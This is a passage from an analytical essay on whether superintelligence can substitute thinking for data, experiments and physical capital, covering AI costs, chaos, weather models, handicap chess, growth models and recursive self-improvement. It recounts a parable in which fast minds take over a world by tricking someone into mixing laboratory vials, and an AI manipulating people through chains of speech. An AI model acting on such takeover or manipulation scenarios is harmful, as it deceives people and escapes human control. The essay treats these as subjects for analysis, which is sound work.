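Any particular AI ability gets cheaper very quickly, even though almost all of these figures suggest that AI is becoming more expensive. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* gives the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%.

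The price of reasoning has fallen in a similar way. ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, estimated that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% in December 2024 at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% at 52 cents. Developers may have prepared their models for this kind of puzzle, so the price of reasoning in general has probably fallen less.

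Chips can't explain a drop of that size, because no chip became hundreds of times cheaper to run in a year. Most of it must come from models that need fewer operations for the same result. In a small example from Hennessy, a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reached 98% of the accuracy of one with 32 billion while using a fifth of the energy. Better methods do substitute for energy and chips, consistent with the weak form of the resource claim.

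The cost of the best model at any given time has, by contrast, risen. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Developers have spent their savings on more ambitious systems, as a family might build a bigger house when materials become cheaper.

A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both when a system will first be able to do a job and when it will be cheap enough to use widely. If a system that can replace a good engineer costs $10,000 an hour at first, and the price of that ability falls tenfold each year, it will cost $10 an hour after three years. Until then, designing a cheaper system might be one of the few jobs worth the expense.

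## Whether thinking can replace data, experiment and material advantage

Better methods have already replaced large amounts of computing. Some forecasters go much further and expect a superintelligence to need very little data and few experiments, because it would learn far more from each observation than people do. The best-known argument for this is a short story.

### That Alien Message

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker in code, at one bit per second. After about six weeks they have sent four million bits, which form a picture of another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. People spend the decades between pictures working out that universe's physics, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

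The story is a parable in which humans play the AI and the senders are slow-witted aliens running the human world as a simulation. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

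He accepts that one yes-or-no observation can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But twenty perfectly chosen observations could pick out one possibility among a million, and a single video frame contains far more than twenty bits. His ideal is the simplicity-weighted search behind AIXI, which needs infinite computing power.

The ending is less favourable to pure thought. The humans take over the aliens' world in three alien days, or half a billion years of human time. They do it by getting access to the aliens' internet, reading their physics papers, sending orders to their laboratories and tricking somebody into mixing the vials, not by studying pictures. So the story is mostly about a fast mind that makes better use of other people's experiments.

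### Kelly's charge of thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized a similar scenario in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog. In the version he quotes, an AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails rush orders to laboratories and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks.

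A simulation of the cell would still have to be checked against a real cell. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a later essay on the same blog, Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out. The check is needed to find out whether the omission matters.

Kelly overstates his case when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without a new measurement. Nobody knows how many other discoveries could be made from published data. Kelly does expect AI to speed up discovery significantly, so he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how much a good thinker can learn from a given set of observations. We can calculate that amount for a falling apple.

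### What a falling apple can reveal

A computational physicist who writes as titotal did many of the calculations in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). A webcam can reveal a surprising amount about a falling apple. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the middle of the red patch moves further than its edges, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame allows an estimate of its acceleration.

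Suppose the camera takes a picture every tenth of a second, and the first three frames show that the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres. These positions fit a constant acceleration, but any three positions would if the observer doesn't know the starting speed. The fourth frame, at 44.1 centimetres, is the first that can test this. Later frames add less and less information, and the 2,001st adds almost none.

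Even a perfect measurement of the apple's acceleration would not reveal its cause. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, apples might have some invisible property like electric charge, or the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. Einstein built general relativity partly on the idea that an observer in a small closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration, so his theory implies that observing the apple can't determine which explanation is right.

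Under Newton's law of gravitation, all masses attract each other, so two apples should drift together. If two 0.1-kilogram apples are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each apple a little over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in converting force to acceleration, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder.

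The same problem arises with the exact form of the law. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, it gets stronger by about 0.3 parts per million as the apple falls one metre. If it weakens with the cube, the figure is about 0.5. No webcam could detect the difference. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

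At the end, titotal reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's law nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the rules that produced them.

titotal interprets Yudkowsky as saying that the superintelligence would think these laws likely, which is stronger than having them on a list. On the weaker reading Yudkowsky may well be right, but a list that includes the correct law among thousands of others is little use to an engineer. To shorten it, the superintelligence has to look at something else. It could probably choose what to look at much better than people do, and this might save centuries of badly aimed experiments.

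A similar ambiguity arises with programs that learn from video. Researchers at Columbia Engineering built one that analyzes video of a moving system and estimates how many variables are needed to describe it. After a few hours it returned eight for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. When they restarted it on the same video, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

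### When errors double

Knowing the right laws may still not be enough to predict what happens. Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere fairly well, but the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If errors double every *d* days, reducing the initial error by a factor of *F* extends the useful forecast by:

extra days = *d* × log₂(*F*)

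If errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 15 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings, and a millionfold improvement extends it by about 30. That doubling time is realistic, since by one estimate a tenfold improvement would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes from about ten days to 15.

The true gain may be smaller. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the smallest errors grow fastest, because they affect small, quick motions such as those inside a cloud. If the first halving of measurement error added 1.5 days to the forecast range, and each later halving added 10% less than the one before, a thousandfold improvement would add about ten days. Even perfect measurement could never add more than 15. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for forecasting a particular day's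 weather at about two weeks.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply chaos theory to AI. They argue that even a system with unlimited computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics, couldn't measure anything perfectly. In a chaotic system, even uncertainty at the scale of atoms can have visible effects surprisingly soon. This limits performance on some tasks so much that a superintelligence would be barely better at them than people are. It could still predict averages, just as we know that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day.

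### AI weather models and the two-week limit

The success of AI weather models is a reason not to declare such limits too early. An old estimate said that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. It was far too high because it assumed a crude method, in which a forecaster had to find a past day that closely matched today. The current models use a better method that doesn't need a matching day, and they learned from about 40 years of records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures with a tiny fraction of the computation.

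Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit on weather forecasts. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, until its forecast fitted the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of cases, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. They argued that no starting conditions should have worked so well if small errors made longer forecasts impossible.

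The method can't forecast tomorrow's weather, because it can only be used once the outcome is known. Many of the adjustments also apparently compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes rather than correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes this explanation more plausible. This time they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. A small add-on, with about 0.25% as many adjustable numbers as the model, improved the ten-day forecast by about as much as new starting conditions had. The same ten days of weather are therefore consistent with errors in either the measurements or the model. They now write that their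 earlier evidence for a longer limit is less certain than they thought, because nobody knows how much of the improvement is real correction and how much is overfitting.

AI weather models are also unreliable evidence of how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent ones and found that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time is skilful for 9.3 days, but the version that moves an hour at a time, which captures more of the fast motions, is skilful for only two. Part of the drop probably comes from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds error. The researchers think the models learn how small motions affect large weather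 patterns on average, without the errors that come from tracking each motion.

Real-time results are more modest. Since August 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a competition for AI forecasts three and four weeks ahead, with more than 45 teams. According to the centre, a growing number of models do better than predicting the usual weather for the time of year. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from the AI Weather Quest* that the best approach in the first three months used machine learning to correct the output of physics-based models. These forecasts are for conditions over a whole week, which are easier to predict than rain on a particular day.

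### Steering without predicting

Some of the more dramatic stories about superintelligence depend on predicting systems that can't be predicted. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that no human could have foreseen. If human behaviour is even partly chaotic, an AI couldn't foresee such a long chain either.

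But few plans need such long chains. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses pinball as an example of chaos. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes more than a centimetre after six bounces. Nobody can plan a whole game in advance, but a good player usually beats a bad one by watching the ball and using the flippers.

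Chess is a cleaner example because it involves no chance. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that we can't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish but can easily predict that it will beat us. That prediction holds when both sides start with the same pieces, but it doesn't show how large a disadvantage Stockfish's skill could overcome.

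### Chess at material odds

Handicap chess games directly measure how well thinking can replace material advantage. The stronger side starts without some of its pieces, so skill and material vary while everything else stays the same. A knight is usually valued at about three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine.

In 2016, the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, with 45 minutes each plus 15 seconds per move. Komodo started two games without a pawn, gave up a rook for a knight in another, and gave Nakamura several free opening moves in the last. Nakamura drew three and lost the fourth. But when Komodo played without a knight in 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat it 5–1, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds per move.

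Komodo chose its moves assuming that its opponent would reply well, which is a bad way to play a losing position. Volunteers who develop another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions to play without a knight, a rook or a queen. These versions avoid exchanging pieces and steer towards positions that people find difficult. The knight version has beaten grandmasters at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes, and the queen version beats many club players. People do much better against all of them with more time to think.

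Superior chess skill can make up for a missing knight against an expert in a hurry, and for a missing queen against an amateur. How much material it can make up for depends on how often the opponent makes mistakes. In a lost position, extra skill doesn't help against an opponent who makes none. For example, even the best player loses with a lone king against a king and queen if the opponent knows a technique that beginners learn in an afternoon.

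Chess is a poor model of the wider world because it overstates the power of thinking in some ways and understates it in others. Both players can see the whole board and know all the rules, so they have nothing to discover by experiment, and an engine can practise on millions of games for the price of electricity. A company or an army has to act on incomplete information and can't replay last year to see what else would have worked. But handicap chess also leaves out the most obvious way to overcome a material disadvantage, which is to acquire more resources. A player can't bring in an extra rook during a game, whereas an intelligent investor who starts with little money can end up with a lot.

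### Mathematics

Thinking alone comes closest to being enough in mathematics, because proofs don't require laboratory work. In July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions from Epoch AI. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

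The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Still, revising the questions could not explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. The problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so they are much easier to score than an open-ended research project, in which somebody also has to decide what is worth proving.

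OpenAI's later results are closer to actual research. In September 2026 it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), with 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company says the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

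The Navier–Stokes result is best treated as a claim until specialists accept it. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for the answer to one famous question about the equations, whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Under its rules, a solution must be published and then gain mathematicians' acceptance over at least two years. Lean can shorten that process considerably, but people still have to check that the statement it verified is the one they care about.

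Even a complete solution wouldn't let anyone predict whether it will rain next month. A theorem about the equations holds for every possible starting point, so forecasters would still have to measure the actual one.

### Where thinking replaces other inputs

In chess and mathematics, a program can try a move or a line of proof at almost no cost, get the result quickly, and reliably tell whether it is good. Together, these three features let a developer use computing power to improve the program's skill without collecting new data from the world. Weather forecasting has some of the same advantages, because 40 years of records provide thousands of practice forecasts with known outcomes, and each new day adds another. Intelligence can still help with problems that lack these features, though it may save something other than time.

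Suppose a manufacturer knows that exactly one of 1,024 additives makes its plastic crack after a year in the sun, and that mixing additives doesn't change their effects. Testing them one after another could take about a thousand years. Putting half of them in one sample, seeing whether it cracks, and then repeating the process with whichever half contains the harmful additive takes ten years.

A really clever chemist could find the responsible additive in one year. She gives each additive a ten-digit binary number and makes ten samples. The first contains every additive whose first digit is one, the second every additive whose second digit is one, and so on. After a year, she can read the responsible additive's number from the samples, writing one for each that cracked and zero for each that didn't. Ten yes-or-no results are also the fewest that could guarantee an answer, by the same limit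 that Yudkowsky described.

A rich but unimaginative rival could make 1,024 samples and test them all at once, which would also take a year. The chemist's ingenuity saves 1,014 samples but no time. Getting the answer sooner would require a faster test, such as heating the plastic to speed up the damage, and evidence that hot plastic cracks for the same reason as plastic in the sun. If nobody has already collected that evidence, collecting it will take at least a year.

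## Economic growth models with cognitive and physical inputs

Economists ask how much more people could produce with their existing machines, buildings and manual labor if thinking became almost free. Physical inputs could still limit output, just as a clever chemist who needs only ten samples must still leave them in the sun for a year. Economists usually start from a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of its inputs.

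### A formula with two inputs

One common choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = [a × P^ρ + (1 − a) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is total output.
- P is physical output, such as building, transport and nursing.
- I is cognitive output, such as design, planning and analysis.
- a is the weight on physical output, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If cognitive work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about σ% more of it relative to physical work.
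- ρ is σ rewritten in the form the formula needs.

The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

Suppose the physical input P and the cognitive input I have equal weight, and P stays at 1. When the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/P + 1/I). Raising I from 1 to 10 then raises output from 1 to 2/1.1, or about 1.82. As I grows towards infinity, 1/I approaches zero and output approaches 2, so output stays below 2 however large the cognitive input becomes. When σ is 2, the same rise in I raises output from 1 to about 4.33, and there is no ceiling.

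| Elasticity σ | Output when I = 10 | Output when I = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | None |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.9, cognitive and physical inputs are still complements, but the ceiling on output from adding cognitive input alone is so high that few forecasts would reach it. Showing that the inputs are complements is therefore very weak evidence against a forecast without an estimate of how strong the complementarity is.

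### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu built a larger model around this formula in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They use the term "intelligence saturation" to mean that extra intelligence achieves less and less when physical inputs stay fixed. Their article for a general audience, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, compares this to baseball, where even an infinitely clever batter would miss some balls because they are out of reach or too fast.

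In this model, physical output comes from workers and physical capital, such as machines and buildings. Cognitive output comes from workers and AI capital, which is roughly compute adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical because somebody has to be in the room. Workers can move freely between the two sectors, and more move into physical jobs as AI takes over cognitive tasks.

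Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between the sectors. They use 0.6, a mid-range estimate of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing, because they think capital resembles the physical input and labour the cognitive one. The analogy is weak because much manufacturing labour is physical.

The weights matter as much as the elasticity. If P and I both start at 1 and P stays fixed, the baseline weight of 0.2 on physical output limits output to about 11 times its starting level. With the alternative weights of 0.35 and 0.1, the limits are about 5 and 32 times, respectively.

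In their baseline simulation, Kording and Marinescu hold both kinds of capital constant and gradually increase the share of cognitive tasks that AI performs. Wages rise at first because cheaper cognitive work makes everyone else more productive, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs and share the same number of machines. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the weights "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory", so the simulation shows that this path is possible but is not evidence that it is likely.

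They also simulate rapid growth in AI capital, with AI taking over all cognitive tasks within five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, growing about a thousandfold in that time, wages rise throughout the transition and level off some time afterwards. If it doubles only every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. With this slower growth and an elasticity of 1.33, wages dip before AI has taken over all cognitive work, and afterwards grow without limit.

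Their historical evidence for saturation is suggestive at best. Computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, even though the technology improved enormously. Research productivity has fallen by 8–10% a year, as the number of researchers has risen and each has contributed less to growth. Both facts fit saturation, but research productivity could also have fallen because people have already found the easy ideas.

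Kording and Marinescu conclude that rapid progress in AI won't fundamentally change how the economy grows. This conclusion also assumes that physical capital and the workforce stay fixed or grow slowly. A reader commenting on their article objected that an intelligent system could design robots and the factories to make them. For that case, their paper suggests relabelling the sectors as work machines can do and work only people can do. The mathematics would still hold, but the forecast might not, because the work only people can do could be a small part of the economy.

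### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) modeled an economy with many tasks. They drew on the economist William Baumol's observation that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did when it was written, so performances become relatively more expensive as other things become cheaper to make. Growth can likewise be limited by the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however well machines do everything else. But they also found that growth could explode if AI automated everything, including research.

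In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they matter. In their model, a machine can completely replace a worker at a particular task, but doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

They first ask what would happen if machines could perform some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of:

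(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

These gains are surprisingly small at low elasticities, partly because the calculation leaves out what displaced workers do next. Suppose workers are spread evenly across all the tasks in an economy, and machines then take over 95% of the tasks and perform them in unlimited amounts. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the displaced workers stop working. If they all move into the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 20 times as many workers, and output rises 72-fold.

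Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing a low elasticity. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below 1, and one review puts the average at 0.3. The share of income paid to computers also fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, although computing power grew enormously, as the formula implies if computing complements everything else. This fall is good evidence about the effect of more computing on tasks that computers already do, but weaker evidence about machines that take over new tasks.

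Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. They asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a method they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they perform at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

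They then simulate the future in a model where output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If this continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. (Infinite income is impossible, so by then the model has stopped describing a real economy.)

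These numbers are provisional. In a May 2026 talk, Jones (2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) raised the fast scenario's growth rate for 2040 from 9.6% to 13%. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026, *Weak links and limits to economic growth*) still considers this too low and expects at least 30% by then, mainly because automation will come sooner.

Jones and Tonetti use Φ to measure how strongly growth feeds back into more growth through research and investment. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. If Φ is below 1 and workers' share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Even their slow scenario, which has a Φ of 0.95, reaches growth of 19% a year in the very long run if the population grows by 1% a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, so a small error in Φ makes a large difference to the result.

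Weak links slow benefits much more than harms. In his paper with the same title as his talk, Jones points out that breaking one link can do great damage. A forecaster could therefore expect modest growth from AI and still worry about an attack on the financial system.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached an even lower number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. Later that year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and, as Jones and Tonetti report, put the gain at 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much.

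Acemoglu's estimate is low mostly because he expects AI to take over few tasks, and complementarity contributes little. He multiplies the share of tasks AI takes over by cost savings drawn from experiments with early chatbots. This method is reasonable for a small change over a short period, but it ignores how the rest of the economy would respond. A forecaster who expects AI to do most cognitive work by 2035 therefore can't just enter a larger share of tasks.

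### What happens when physical output grows

The ceiling in the worked example is twice P, so it rises with P. American capital grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. Over ten years, the ceiling would rise from 2 to about 2.8 if P grew at that rate, and to 2,048 if P doubled every year.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, agree with Kording and Marinescu that physical capital and cognitive work are complements. But they expect people to respond to abundant cognitive work by building more capital, so in the long run capital, cognitive work and output grow at the same rate. Compute and robots then become the bottleneck, and their owners eventually receive almost all income. Economists can therefore agree that capital and cognitive work are complements (σ < 1) and still disagree about whether growth levels off.

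Capital accumulation can turn a one-time gain from intelligence into permanently faster growth. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with $2.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output. People invest 20 cents of each dollar of output, and 5% of the capital wears out every year, so capital grows by 0.20/2.50 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If unlimited thinking doubles what each machine produces and then has no further effect, capital grows by 0.20/1.25 − 0.05, or 11% a year, and doubles in less than seven years instead of 23. Growth stays this fast only if the new machines don't need more workers, because the workforce can't grow at 11% a year.

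In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30% a year. Their main argument for such growth is that doubling both workers and machines doubles output even without new ideas, because any number of workers can use the same idea. The extra workers also discover new ideas, so output more than doubles. Higher output does little to increase the number of human workers, because richer people don't have more children. If AI systems could do the work, firms could use their profits to build more of them, which would raise output further.

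Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to predictions of explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. Another review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), also treats capital that can replace labour as one route to such growth.

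Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, simulates this feedback. Investment in chips and software increases effective compute, more effective compute lets AI perform more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Growth in the model can become explosive, but users have to choose how much compute full automation would require and accept that enough compute would eventually automate physical tasks too. GATE is useful for working out what follows from these assumptions, but it can't show that robots will be able to do physical work such as rewiring an old house.

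Some models of explosive growth exclude bottlenecks from the start. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes one that sets the elasticity between tasks at exactly 1, where no task can hold back the others. The researchers say so openly, and consider bottlenecks an important feature of the real economy. When they add them, AI's contribution to growth trails off unless it takes over new tasks fast enough. (Whether researchers can substitute for compute inside AI laboratories is a separate dispute about the same parameter.)

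### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI would eventually make P grow explosively as well. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, who become much more productive.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
3. Very small machines do the building, which is usually called nanotechnology.

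Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. With equal weights and a fixed P, better thinking could raise total output tenfold only if the elasticity were at least 0.77, well above the estimates that Jones and Tonetti or Kording and Marinescu use. The tenfold estimate therefore requires either an unusually high elasticity or rapid growth in the number of machines.

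They think that in the second stage, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates that physical output would double about once a year in a fully automated economy. The estimate uses input–output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other industry.

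Doubling the capital stock in a year is very demanding. If 5% of capital wears out each year, each dollar of it has to produce $1.05 of output a year, even if people consume none of it. A dollar of capital now produces about 40 cents of output a year, and human workers contribute much of that. An automated economy could get more from each dollar, because much existing capital is housing, which robots don't need, and factories could run all night. A yearly doubling is conceivable, but it depends on equipment that nobody has yet operated without people.

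If the doubling time for self-replicating industry is right, the size of the initial investment hardly matters. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* finds that the whole economy would double in about five years if 13% of GDP went into such industry, and in about twelve years if only 0.1% did. The larger investment is 130 times the smaller one, or about seven doublings, so a sector that doubles once a year would make up the difference in about seven years.

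The weakest assumption is that the robot factories can make everything they need. Suppose 2% of their inputs must come from an outside industry that takes five years to expand. The factories can keep doubling until they use all of that industry's output, and then they have to wait. High-bandwidth memory and new transmission lines are plausible examples of such inputs. AI might shorten these delays, but setting a one-year doubling time at the start of a model already assumes that it will.

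Energy would eventually limit growth too. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, and sunlight delivers several thousand times as much to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to output, the economy could double about twelve times before it used as much energy as that sunlight supplies.

### The number nobody has measured

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. In growth models, the strength of these constraints depends on the elasticity of substitution between inputs. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that an unlimited supply would add 19% to output at an elasticity of 0.3 and 84% at 0.6. At an elasticity of 1, there is no limit. The more important disagreement is probably about the physical input, P, because even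 the low elasticity allows very fast growth if machines can build more machines without people.

The models can't supply these numbers for technologies that don't exist yet. Estimates of the elasticity come from periods when capital or labour became somewhat cheaper, and they may not apply if thinking becomes a thousand times cheaper. New technology can also change the elasticity. A consultant once had to fly abroad to meet a client there face to face, but video calls can now replace many of those flights. Robots could do the same for work that currently requires human hands, and past data can't show how much of it they will be able to do.

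The share of income paid to owners of compute and robots could help show whether AI can do every task. Growiec and colleagues expect this share to rise towards 100% if it can, whereas Jones and Tonetti find that capital's share eventually falls to zero if some tasks always need people. Watching it may not settle the question soon, though, because in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task.

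## Evidence from automated AI research

AI research, a small industry, already provides some data on how far thinking can replace physical inputs, because AI systems do much of the work and the main physical input is compute.

Automated AI research is also the hardest test of the resource claim. AI research falls somewhere between mathematics, which needs little except thought, and drug trials, which need patients. Its product is software, which developers can copy for almost nothing, and a researcher may think of a new training method in an afternoon. But testing the method requires training a model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If better researchers could do without most of these experiments, recursive self-improvement could keep accelerating on existing chips. Otherwise, its speed would depend on how quickly companies can build and power new data centres.

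### A model of self-improvement

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how little compute it needs. If S doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

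growth rate of S = constant × R^λ × S^(−β)

- R is research effort.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, progress is half as fast after each doubling of S.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that R grows in proportion to S because better software lets the same chips do more work. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, and a first doubling that takes a year:

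| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 years |

At λ = 1.2, any number of doublings would fit into eight years, so the formula must stop being accurate before then. A λ above 1 is unusual, but progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, for example when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

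The assumption that effort grows in proportion to S is generous, because it ignores research tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology, which gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that need a human. The tasks are complements in this model, so a company with a million automated programmers would still be held back if it had nobody to choose the experiments.

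### Chalmers, Thorstad and harder ideas

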